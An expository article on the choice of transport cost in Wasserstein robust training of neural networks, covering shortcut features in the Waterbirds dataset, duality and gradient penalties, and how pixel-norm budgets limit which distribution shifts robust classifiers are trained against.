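# The choice of transport cost in Wasserstein robust training of neural networks

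## Wasserstein robust training and the role of the transport cost

Wasserstein robust training fits a machine-learning model so that it keeps working when the data change. Ordinary training lowers the model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, over a fixed set of training examples. Wasserstein robust training lowers the average loss under the worst distribution of examples within a set distance of the training data. The distance comes from optimal transport, a field that began with Gaspard Monge's 1781 work on moving earth. It is defined by a function called the transport cost, which assigns a number to changing one example into another. The choice of this function determines which changes in the data the model is trained to handle.

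### A classifier that looks at the background

An image classifier can get most of its answers right without using the object it is meant to identify. Suppose it has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and nearly every waterbird in its training photographs sits on water. Checking for water in the background then works almost as well as checking the bird's bill or feet, and it may be easier to learn.

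*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset built around this failure that has become its standard illustration. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Out of 4,795 training images, 184 show a landbird on water and only 56 show a waterbird on land.

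The bird is the core feature, the property that determines the label in every setting of interest. The background is a shortcut (many papers say "spurious feature"), which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A distribution shift is a change in the mix of examples between training and use, such as waterbirds appearing on land more often. To see how much a model depends on the shortcut, researchers split the test images into the four combinations of bird and background and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination where the model does worst.

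Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way, and it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 difficult ones, so the weakness showed only on new images. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports 74.9% for the same type of network, and 33.4% after removing the 240 training images in which bird and background disagree.

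Newer and larger models still have this problem. Roder and Schweighofer also tested Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text, without training it on the dataset. Its worst-group accuracy was 70.6%, even though their prompt told it to ignore the background. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, found worst-group accuracies of about 51% for CLIP and SigLIP 2, which match images to captions, again with no further training. They then retrained CLIP's encoder, the part that turns an image into a vector of features, so that images of one bird on many random backgrounds gave nearly the same vector. With that encoder, worst-group accuracy reached 91.8% even when every bird in the classifier's training set matched its background. The method needs cut-out birds, so a person or a segmentation tool must identify which pixels show the bird. A transport cost can also encode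 this kind of information.

### From reweighting to transport

Sagawa and colleagues' own remedy was to minimize the loss on the worst of the four groups. With strong regularization (a penalty that stops the network from fitting the training set perfectly), this raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. But the method only changes how much weight each group gets, so it cannot supply a kind of image that the training set lacks. In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, it scored 82.2% with the full training set and 27.6% when the set held no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water.

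Transport can, because it moves probability from the examples in the training set to examples that are not there. Write an example as z, meaning an image together with its label. The transport cost c(z, z′) is the price of moving one unit of probability from z to z′. It is never negative, and staying put is free. A coupling is a complete plan for turning one distribution, P, into another, Q: it lists how much probability goes from each z to each z′, with totals that match P at the start and Q at the end. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the two distributions as piles of dirt and the coupling as the plan for shovelling one into the shape of the other. The Wasserstein distance is the average price of the cheapest plan:

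W(P, Q) = minimum over couplings of the average of c(z, z′)

Three points are enough to see this at work. Put A, B and C at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line and let the cost be the squared distance, so that A to B costs 1, B to C costs 1 and A to C costs 4. P has probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at the three points, and Q has 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. One plan carries 0.3 directly from A to C, at a price of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. A cheaper plan shifts 0.3 from A to B and 0.3 from B to C:

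| From | To A | To B | To C | Total in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total in Q | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |

This plan's total transport cost is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6, and no plan has a lower cost, so the Wasserstein distance between P and Q is 0.6.

The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around P is the set of all distributions that P can be transformed into at an average transport cost of at most ρ. With ρ = 0.6, Q is just inside the ball. If the cost of moving from B to C doubles and the other costs stay the same, the minimum average cost rises to 0.9 and Q is outside the ball, although P, Q and ρ have not changed.

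### The training problem and its dual

Let P be the training distribution, which gives each of the n training examples a probability of 1/n, and let ℓ(θ; z) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on example z. Wasserstein robust training solves

minimize over θ the maximum, over all Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ, of the average loss under Q.

The literature often describes the inner maximization over Q as an adversary in a game against the model, but the formula applies equally well when there is no attacker.

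Searching over all distributions in a ball sounds hopeless. What makes it feasible is a duality theorem, which Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, state for continuous losses and costs. It replaces the budget ρ with a penalty γ, a price per unit of transport cost:

worst average loss in the ball = minimum over γ ≥ 0 of [ γρ + the mean of φ(θ; z) over the training data ]

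where φ(θ; z) = maximum over z′ of [ ℓ(θ; z′) − γ c(z, z′) ].

The function φ is the robust surrogate loss. It is the highest loss obtainable by altering one training example, after subtracting the penalty for the alteration.

One direction of the theorem is easy to check. Every Q in the ball can be reached by a coupling with an average cost of at most ρ. The loss at each destination equals (loss − γ × cost) + γ × cost. The term in parentheses is at most the surrogate loss of the starting example, and γ × cost averages at most γρ. The right-hand side is therefore an upper bound on the worst loss for every γ. It is harder to prove that the best γ makes the bound exact.

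Under a shared budget, moving one example further leaves less for the others, but a fixed penalty γ per unit of transport cost lets each example be perturbed independently. Each example moves to wherever its loss minus the penalty is highest, so a larger γ means weaker perturbations. Suppose a training example starts at A on the line above, and its loss is 0.1 at A, 1 at B and 3 at C. With γ = 1, the loss minus the penalty is 0.1 at A, 0 at B and −1 at C, so the example stays at A. With γ = 0.8, the values are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.2, and it moves to B. With γ = 0.5, they are 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and it moves to C.

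Sinha and colleagues train networks on a relaxation of this problem. They fix γ in advance instead of prescribing ρ, and minimize the mean surrogate loss. Afterwards, they measure the radius as the average transport cost of the altered examples.

### The training loop

Each round of their algorithm has three steps.

1. Draw an example z from the training data.
2. Starting from z, change the example by gradient ascent, in small moves that each raise ℓ(θ; z′) − γ c(z, z′), until z′ is close to the maximum. Sinha and colleagues used 15 such moves in their experiments.
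3. Update the model's parameters with an ordinary gradient step, computed on the altered example z′ in place of z.

If the altered example z′ is an exact maximum, the last step can update θ without accounting for how z′ moves when θ changes. A small change in z′ then has no first-order effect on the objective being maximized, so the gradient of the surrogate loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at z′. In their implementation, the whole procedure took 5 to 10 times as long as standard training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

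The second step can fail because gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum. Sinha and colleagues avoid this with two conditions. The loss must be smooth in the input, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most some constant L, and γ must be larger than L. If the cost is half the squared Euclidean distance, it curves upward by exactly 1 in every direction, while the loss curves upward by at most L. The loss minus γ times the cost therefore has a curvature of at most L − γ. If L is 3 and γ is 4, for example, the curvature is at most −1. Because the function bends downward everywhere, it has a single peak, and each step of gradient ascent reduces the distance to that peak by a constant factor.

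Without smoothness, the inner problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method for it is known. This applies to networks built from ReLUs, common units whose response has a kink at zero, so Sinha and colleagues used a smooth alternative. If γ is small, the inner problem may have more than one peak, and the method becomes a heuristic like competing methods. The guarantees therefore cover only what Sinha and colleagues call "small to moderate" robustness. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their chosen γ gave a single-peaked inner problem for 98% of the training images.

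The argument also requires the cost to curve upward strongly enough, in every direction the example can move, to outweigh the loss. Squared Euclidean distance meets this condition, but a distance computed from a neural network's features may not, because two different images can have the same features, and the cost between them is then zero.

### Average budgets and per-example budgets

The radius ρ limits the average cost, so it only loosely limits how far any single example can move. With 100 images, a cost equal to the distance moved, and a radius of 1, every image may move by 1, or one image may move by 100 while the other 99 stay where they are. If the cost is the squared distance, one image can still move by up to 10.

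The usual definition of the Wasserstein distance has a parameter, the order p, that controls how heavily long moves count. The order-p distance averages the p-th power of the distance moved and then takes the p-th root. As p grows, the longest moves dominate the average, and at infinite order only the longest move counts, so no example in a ball of radius r may move further than r. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that the worst-case expected loss over this ball equals the average loss when each example is separately given its worst perturbation within distance r. Minimising this average is ordinary adversarial training, the standard defence against small malicious changes to an input.

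For the same radius, an average budget gives a stronger adversary than a per-example budget. If no example moves further than r, the average movement cannot exceed r, so the finite-order ball contains the infinite-order ball and more. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) states this for every finite order from 1 upward. In experiments from *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025), one network kept 57.05% accuracy against a per-example attack but only 42.99% against an order-2 attack.

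The distinction between per-example and average budgets matters for shortcuts because replacing an image's background is a large change. A per-example budget too small for the swap rules it out for every image, while an average budget can allow it for a few images if the rest barely change.

A per-example limit of r is also a choice of transport cost. It is equivalent to setting the cost to zero for moves up to r and to a positive value for longer moves, with a total budget of zero. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses this kind of translation to turn an infinite-order Wasserstein ball of radius r into a transport ball of radius 0.

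### The open choice

The theory places very few restrictions on the transport cost. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) allows any non-negative function, including one with infinite values, that meets a mild continuity condition called lower semicontinuity, which prevents the function from jumping up at an isolated point. Sinha and colleagues assign an infinite cost to changes of label, and they point out that one could do the same for changes to any pixel outside a small region of the image. The guarantees for the training loop also require the cost to have strong curvature, but many costs meet this condition.

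Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, advise that the cost should reflect what is known about the data. For Waterbirds, we know that only the bird matters, not the scenery. A cost that is low for changes to the scenery and high for changes to the bird would bring waterbirds on land into the ball, even if the training set had none. Squared pixel distance tends to assign a higher cost to changing the scenery than to changing the bird, since the background usually fills more of the picture. The duality theorem holds for both costs, so it does not determine which one to use.

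## How the cost decides which shifts the model trains against

For a linear model, the worst distribution in the Wasserstein ball can be derived with simple algebra, which shows exactly how the transport cost affects training. The adversary mostly changes features that have a low transport cost and large weights in the model. Training therefore shrinks the weights on low-cost features and leaves those on high-cost features largely unchanged. The same is approximately true of neural networks if the changes are small.

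### The worst shift for a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each feature x_i of an input by a weight w_i and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. The labels are y = +1 and y = −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of the score. Its margin on an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right and grows as the score moves further to the correct side of zero.

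Let the cost of changing an input by δ = (δ_1, δ_2, …) be

c = Σ a_i δ_i²

where a_i is the price of changing feature i, chosen by hand or learned from data. Label changes have infinite cost. The average budget is ρ per example, and for now the adversary's goal is to make the mean margin as low as possible.

Changing feature i by a small extra amount lowers the margin in proportion to |w_i|. Because the cost is squared, that extra amount costs more the further the feature has already moved: the rate is 2a_i|δ_i|. The best plan equalizes the fall in margin per unit of cost, |w_i| / (2a_i|δ_i|), across all features. If it were higher for one feature than for another, shifting some budget to that feature would lower the margin further. The moves are therefore proportional to |w_i|/a_i, and spending the whole budget fixes their size:

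|δ_i| = √ρ × (|w_i|/a_i) / √(Σ w_j²/a_j)

Every example moves by this amount, in the direction that lowers its margin. Multiplying each move by its weight and adding up gives the total damage:

fall in mean margin = √(ρ Σ w_i²/a_i)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other plan has a larger effect. If a fixed penalty γ replaces the budget, the moves are |w_i|/(2γa_i), in the same proportions as before.

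This fall is the penalty that robust training imposes on the weights. Multiplying a feature's transport cost by 100 divides its contribution to the sum by 100. The penalty rises with |w_i| at a rate of |δ_i|, the distance the adversary moves feature i, so training pushes down hardest on the weights of the features that the adversary moves furthest.

### A core feature and a shortcut

Suppose the first feature is a core feature, the second is a shortcut, the model's weights are w = (1, 2), and ρ = 1. If both features have equal weights in the transport cost, a = (1, 1), then Σ w_i²/a_i = 1 + 4 = 5. The core feature moves by 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 and the shortcut by 2/√5 ≈ 0.89, which lowers the mean margin by √5 ≈ 2.24.

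With a cost weight of 100 on the core feature and 1 on the shortcut, the core feature moves by about 0.005 and the shortcut by about 1.00, so the model trains almost entirely against changes in the shortcut. With the weights swapped, the moves are about 0.98 and 0.02, and the model trains against changes in the core feature.

The learned weights also depend on how well each feature predicts the label. Suppose that in the training data the core feature averages 1 in the direction of the label and the shortcut averages 2, so the shortcut is the stronger signal. The weights (1, 2) then give a mean margin of 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Many other weights give the same mean margin, including (5, 0) and (0, 2.5). Among these, the penalty is lowest when each weight is proportional to the feature's coefficient in the transport cost times its average signal.

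| Prices (core, shortcut) | Moves against w = (1, 2) | Fall in mean margin | Lowest-penalty weights with mean margin 5 | Their mean margin if the shortcut reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.45, 0.89) | 2.24 | (1.00, 2.00) | −3.00 |
| (100, 1) | (0.005, 1.00) | 2.00 | (4.81, 0.10) | 4.62 |
| (1, 100) | (0.98, 0.02) | 1.02 | (0.01, 2.49) | −4.98 |

When the transport cost is the same for both features, the weights stay at (1, 2) and the model still depends mainly on the shortcut. Raising the cost of changing the core feature shifts the model away from the shortcut. If changing the shortcut has a high cost instead, the model relies almost completely on the shortcut and fails badly if it starts to indicate the wrong label.

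This does not show up in the robust objective. With its lowest-penalty weights, the model in the last row has a worst-case mean margin of 4.75 in its own ball, compared with 4.51 for the model in the middle row. The two figures cover different sets of shifts, so the higher one does not mean that the model is safer in use.

The reversal lies far outside the ball in the middle row. It requires an average change of 4 in the shortcut, which has a transport cost of at least 16, and the budget is only 1. The model still handles the reversal because, in a linear model, a small weight on the shortcut limits the effect of a change of any size.

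### Exact penalties for common losses

Training minimizes a loss, and for several standard losses the penalty has an exact formula that uses the dual norm. If g(δ) measures the size of a change δ in x, its dual norm g\*(w) is the largest change in the score w·x that a change of size 1 can produce. For g(δ) = √(Σ a_i δ_i²), the dual norm is √(Σ w_i²/a_i), the quantity derived above. If g is the largest change in any single feature, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. For w = (1, 2), that sum is 3, compared with 2.24 for Euclidean distance.

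Wang, Si and Liu (2026), in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the formulas for inputs that can take any real value and labels that cannot change. For linear regression with squared error and the squared cost g²,

worst-case mean squared error = (√(mean squared error) + √ρ g\*(w))²

For classification with the cost g, not squared,

worst-case mean loss = mean loss + ρ g\*(w)

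The second formula holds for the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−margin), and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). Both formulas have the form of regularized training, in which the transport cost determines the regularizer and the radius sets its strength. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, also prove the classification result and point out that the penalty on a weight vector is largest when the transport cost of moving probability along that vector is lowest.

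The results of Wang and colleagues also cover costs that are infinite in some directions. If the cost of changing the core feature is infinite, its term w_1²/a_1 disappears, and only the shortcut's weight is penalized. The cost can also be high along a particular combination of features, which shrinks the penalty on weights along that combination. As the cost of changing a feature approaches zero, its term grows without limit unless its weight is zero, so a linear model must give zero weight to any feature with zero cost.

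Even when the transport cost of changing the core feature is infinite, the model may still use the shortcut because it helps fit the training data. With the logistic or hinge loss, changing the margin by one unit changes the loss by at most 1. A shortcut weight of w_2 can therefore lower the mean loss by at most |w_2| times the average absolute value of the shortcut, while the penalty adds ρ|w_2|/√a_2. The weight must be zero once the radius ρ exceeds √a_2 times that average, which is the transport cost of setting the shortcut to zero in every training example. With a smaller radius, the weight can remain nonzero if the core feature alone leaves many examples misclassified.

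Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain why the cost enters only through the dual norm by looking at the margins instead of the inputs. If labels cannot change, an adversary restricted to a Wasserstein ball of radius r, of any order, can produce exactly the margin distributions within r × g\*(w) of the original one, where g\*(w) is the dual norm of the linear model's weights. For a given model and radius, two costs with the same dual norm therefore give the same worst-case loss, whatever the loss function.

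Wu and colleagues prove, however, that for orders above 1, which include squared costs, the penalty simply adds to the mean of a convex loss for every data distribution only if the loss is a straight line or has the V shape of an absolute value. The mean margin is linear, so the additive formula holds for it. For the logistic and hinge losses, the mean loss plus √ρ g\*(w) is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss under a squared cost. The worst-case loss still cannot fall when g\*(w) rises, so training still discourages reliance on features with a low transport cost.

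Squaring the cost also changes the worst-case distribution. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that with an unsquared cost and a linear model, the adversary can approach the worst case by moving a vanishing share of probability extremely far. With 100 training examples and ρ = 1, for instance, it can move one hundredth of a single example a distance of 10,000. With a squared cost, the same move would use 10,000 times the budget. Pixel values are bounded, so no image lies that far away, and the classification formula is an upper bound for images.

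### Neural networks and the gradient penalty

A neural network has no fixed weight for each input feature. Close to a training example, though, its loss is nearly linear in the input, and the gradient ∇ℓ (the list of slopes of the loss, one for each input feature) plays the part of w. García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks*, prove the corresponding formula for residual networks, the family that includes ResNet-50. For a squared cost g², it reads

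worst-case mean loss = mean loss + √ρ × √(mean of g\*(∇ℓ)²) + an error of order ρ

The formula requires the loss to have bounded second derivatives. It is otherwise not specific to networks, and *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) uses the same kind of small-radius expansion for stochastic optimization in general.

For the weighted cost, g\*(∇ℓ)² is the sum of the squared slopes, each divided by its weight a_i. Training therefore flattens the loss in directions where a_i is small and allows steep slopes where it is large. The training loop with a fixed γ has this effect without computing the penalty. When the moves are small, the altered example differs from the original in feature i by (slope in feature i)/(2γa_i), and the robust surrogate loss exceeds the ordinary loss by about g\*(∇ℓ)²/(4γ). Another option, known as double backpropagation, is to add the gradient penalty to the loss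 directly and minimize the sum.

A network's loss has a different slope at each example, unlike the linear classifier's mean margin, so the adversary divides its budget unevenly among the examples. If g\*(∇ℓ) is 1 for one image and 3 for another, the adversary moves the second image three times as far, which uses nine times as much of the budget.

The gradient penalty depends on the slopes of the loss at the training examples. An unsquared cost can instead produce a penalty on the steepest slope of the loss anywhere. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) links this second penalty to order-1 Wasserstein balls, which use an unsquared cost, and the gradient penalty to order-2 balls, which use a squared cost.

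For photographs, the transport cost has to depend on what the image contains. In the two-feature example, the second number is always the shortcut, but in Waterbirds the same pixel can show feathers in one image and water in the next. A fixed weight for each pixel therefore cannot assign a high cost to changing the bird and a low cost to changing the background in every image.

### Where the approximation fails

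The gradient penalty can badly underestimate the effect of large changes. Under the logistic loss, an example with a margin of 5 has a loss of about 0.007 and a slope of about the same magnitude. If a change lowers the margin by 10, the first-order formula predicts a loss of about 0.07, but the true loss at a margin of −5 is about 5.01. Replacing the background of a photograph can cause this kind of drop in the margin. A network that classifies its training images with high confidence may therefore have almost no gradient penalty and still fail when the background changes.

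Known error bounds do not help much here. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) proves that the worst-case loss is at least the mean loss plus the gradient penalty minus an error term. The error term grows with a higher power of the radius than the penalty, so the bound is informative only when the radius is small.

For unsquared costs, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give an upper bound on the worst-case mean loss that holds at every radius. If labels cannot change, the bound is the mean loss plus a penalty proportional to ρ times the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. A weighted cost changes only the first layer's factor, by dividing the weights on input i by √a_i. The bound can be very loose because successive layers need not stretch the same direction most.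 Computing the network's true steepest slope is NP-hard even for two layers of ReLUs.

Curvature also limits the accuracy of the gradient approximation. With a per-example limit of r, García Trillos and García Trillos derive a next term equal to r²/2 times the average curvature of the loss in the direction of the gradient. If the gradients are very small compared with r, the leading term is instead r²/2 times the largest upward curvature in any direction, and the most damaging change may involve different features from those indicated by the gradient. ReLU networks also violate the condition on second derivatives because they have kinks.

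Sauldubois (2026) proves an exact second-order formula in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, but the formula's conditions rarely hold for a trained network. Slopes must stay away from zero and, when the objective is an ordinary average loss, the loss must curve downward. The logistic loss curves upward as a function of the margin, and its slope is close to zero for confident, correct predictions. The data distribution must also give no single point positive probability, which rules out any finite training set.

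The expansion also assumes a fixed transport cost. A feature-space cost, which measures the distance between an encoder's outputs, changes whenever training updates the encoder. Suppose a linear classifier with weights v takes the encoder's features as input, and the cost is the squared distance between features. If the features can be adjusted freely, the dual-norm penalty is √ρ times the length of v. Multiplying all the features by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, including those that depend on the background, but reduces the penalty to a tenth.

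A changing encoder also complicates the training step. With a fixed cost, the gradient of the surrogate loss is the gradient of the ordinary loss at the altered example. If the cost depends on the model's parameters, the gradient also includes minus γ times the gradient of the cost. Gradient descent with this term pushes the encoder to increase the cost by moving the altered example's features further from those of the original. If the two images differ only in their backgrounds, the encoder becomes more sensitive to the background. Leaving the term out avoids this effect, but the updates then no longer follow the gradient of the surrogate loss.

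Freezing the encoder solves both problems, and the exact linear formulas then apply to the classifier on top of it. However, the classifier may be trained to resist impossible inputs. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues study kernel methods, which fit a linear model to a fixed and possibly infinite set of features, and note that a ball in feature space can contain distributions that no distribution of real inputs in the corresponding ball produces. A frozen encoder has the same limitation, since the adversary may choose feature vectors that no image produces.

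## Pixel norms and the shifts they cover

Most research on robust image classifiers measures changes with a pixel norm, which compares two images value by value. A pixel norm needs no labels or second network, but it treats pixels in the object and the background alike. The budgets researchers normally use allow only changes too faint to recolour a photograph or replace its background. A budget large enough to allow those changes also allows changes to the object itself.

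### What counts as near

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three channels has 3,072 values, which run from 0 to 1 in the examples below. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, uses this size. Three norms are common for the difference δ between two images:

- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|δ_i|.
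- ℓ2 is the Euclidean distance, √(Σδ_i²).
- ℓ∞ is the largest change in any single value.

| Change to the image | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One black pixel turns white | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Every value rises by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One colour channel shifts by 0.5 | 512 | 16 | 0.5 |
| New background on three quarters of the image, each value changing by 0.25 | 576 | 12 | 0.25 |
| New object on the other quarter, each value changing by 0.25 | 192 | 6.93 | 0.25 |

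A white speck and a barely visible brightening of the whole picture are almost equally far from the original image in ℓ2 distance. The speck is much closer than the brightening in ℓ1, which favours changes to a few values, while the brightening is much closer in ℓ∞, which favours faint changes everywhere.

The colour shift changes 1,024 values by 0.5 each, so its ℓ2 distance is √(1,024 × 0.25) = 16, though a person would still recognize the object. The usual per-example budgets on CIFAR-10 are 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. The colour shift exceeds these by factors of 32 and 16, and the new background exceeds them by factors of 24 and 8.

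Limiting the average distance over images, rather than the distance for each image, helps very little. An order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.5 allows an average squared ℓ2 distance of 0.25. The colour shift has a squared distance of 16² = 256, so the ball allows it on at most one image in 1,024, with all the others unchanged. With ℓ∞ and a radius of 8/255, the same calculation gives one image in 254.

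### The MNIST experiments

The main image experiments of Sinha and colleagues cover only small changes. They trained a network with three convolutional layers on MNIST, using squared ℓ2 distance as the transport cost. They set the penalty γ to about 0.37, which is 0.04 times the average ℓ2 length of a training image (9.21). For comparison, they trained one network in the ordinary way and three with per-example adversarial training. In those three, they limited the change to each image to the root-mean-square distance that their own method had moved the training images.

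All five networks classified at least 99% of the unaltered test digits correctly. Sinha and colleagues then attacked the test digits by repeatedly changing each image in the direction that increased the loss, and pulling it back whenever it left the allowed distance. Every adversarially trained network made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and the Wasserstein-trained network made the fewest. This was true under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits, although training had used only ℓ2.

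The advantage depended on small budgets. When Sinha and colleagues enlarged the budget by halving γ, the inner maximization no longer had a single peak for more than 10% of the training images, and the methods differed less clearly. They also compared their network with ones trained under a per-example ℓ∞ limit. At the larger training budget, their network did better on unaltered digits and under imperceptible attacks, but worse under large attacks, especially in ℓ∞.

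The squared ℓ∞ distance depends only on the largest change to any pixel. As a transport cost, it therefore does not curve upward in every direction, and the guarantee for the inner maximization no longer holds. Sinha and colleagues used a heuristic solver instead and found similar trends.

Sinha and colleagues also took an image of an 8 and lowered γ until each network misclassified the altered version. The Wasserstein-trained network predicted a 3, and its errors on such images looked reasonable to a human because the changes had turned one digit into another. They see this as a strength of the method, since it means that the network's gradients point toward real digits. But it is a risk in training, because when γ is low enough, the adversary alters the core feature while the infinite label cost keeps the old label in place.

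### Flexibility across images and across pixels

In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) separate two choices that are easy to confuse. The order p of the Wasserstein distance determines how freely the adversary can distribute its changes across images. At order 2 the images share one budget, while at infinite order each image has the same limit. The index r of the pixel norm determines how freely the adversary can distribute changes across the pixels within an image. With ℓ∞ every pixel value has the same limit, while with ℓ2 the adversary can concentrate its changes on a few values.

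Bai and colleagues attacked leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist pixel attacks. The table gives the average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set:

| Pixel norm and radius | Same limit for every image | Average budget, order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.66% | 45.46% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 75.78% | 61.69% |

The lower figures on the right required a new attack. With DLR, a standard attack loss, the average-budget attack left accuracy at 79.00% for ℓ∞, higher than under the per-example attack. DLR keeps rewarding changes to images that the network already gets wrong. Bai and colleagues set the loss to zero for those images, so the adversary can change images near the decision boundary only slightly and use the rest of its budget on images further away.

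Letting the size of the change vary across images allows few changes of colour or scenery. In ℓ2, the average budget lowers accuracy by about 14 points, or roughly 1,400 of the 10,000 test images, but it allows at most nine colour shifts of 0.5. Nearly all the additional errors must therefore come from much smaller changes.

A 2025 follow-up, *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks*, fine-tunes five robust networks from RobustBench against these attacks. Training runs for up to 20 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, with an order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius 8/255 in ℓ∞. Accuracy under the average-budget attack rose for all five networks, by 1.15 to 9.66 points, with the largest gain from 43.76% to 53.42%.

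Accuracy on unaltered images fell for all five networks, by 1 to 3.6 points. Per-example robustness improved for the two networks originally trained only on CIFAR-10, but fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the three originally trained with extra images. These tests measure resistance to pixel attacks, so they don't show how the networks handle new colours or backgrounds.

### Enlarging the radius

Enlarging the per-example ℓ∞ radius to 0.5, to cover a colour shift that the usual radius misses, also lets the adversary turn every test image into the same plain grey one. An image with every value at 0.5 is within that distance of every possible image. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can then get more than 10% right.

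Less extreme radii can also create conflicts. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, start from a simple observation: if an adversary can turn two images of different classes into the same image, any classifier gets at most one of them right. They express this as a transport problem between two classes. Pairing an image from one class with an image from the other costs 0 if their allowed changes overlap and 1 if they do not. When the classes are equally common,

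lowest possible error under attack = (1 − C) / 2

where C is the average cost of the cheapest pairing. If that pairing matches a fifth of the images at cost 0, then C = 0.8, and every classifier is wrong on at least 10% of the attacked examples.

Under a pixel norm, the midpoint between two images at distance d is d/2 from each, so the balls around them overlap once the radius reaches d/2. Per-example balls can contain a harmless shift of size s without overlap between classes only if s is less than half the smallest distance between images of different classes.

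Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this smallest distance in four image datasets. Two of them are SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains larger photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes |
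|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. In all four datasets, the distance between classes is more than twice the usual budget. Yang and colleagues prove that, when classes are separated in this way, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class can be perfectly accurate and resist every change up to half the separation. Pixel robustness at the usual budgets therefore need not conflict with accuracy on these datasets.

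This argument does not extend to the colour shift, which measures 0.5, because half the separation for CIFAR-10 is only 0.106. Avoiding conflict at a radius of 0.5 would require classes more than 1 apart in ℓ∞, but no two images are that far apart. The new background is 0.25 from the original, which is also more than the distance between the closest differently labelled training images.

Yang and colleagues' figures also imply a bound on ℓ2 distance, since two images that differ by at most 0.212 in each of 3,072 values are at most 0.212 × √3,072 ≈ 11.75 apart. CIFAR-10 therefore contains two images of different classes that are closer together than a photograph is to its recoloured version (distance 16) or to the version with a new background (distance 12). An adversary with a radius of 16 could replace one image of this pair with the other and keep the old label. It could also turn many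 pictures plain grey, because an image whose values differ from 0.5 by a root-mean-square average of 0.25 is only 13.9 from plain grey.

The smallest distance describes only the closest pair. Most images are further from other classes, so a moderate increase in the radius may create few conflicts. But a finite dataset makes classes look more separate than they are, because it lacks most of the images that could lie between them. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* notes that, under strong attacks, the lowest possible error can be zero on a sample but positive for the distribution behind it. The paper therefore replaces each data point with a small Gaussian cloud and recomputes the bound.

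More classes create more opportunities for overlap. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) computes lower bounds on adversarial risk for 200 MNIST images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. The lowest possible risk rises with the budget. Accounting for overlaps among more classes at once tightens the bounds, but makes little difference at small budgets.

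*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes a related problem that it calls misalignment, in which an image is closer to an image of another class than to any other image of its own class. As the ball around such an image grows, it includes an image of the wrong class before it includes another image of the right one.

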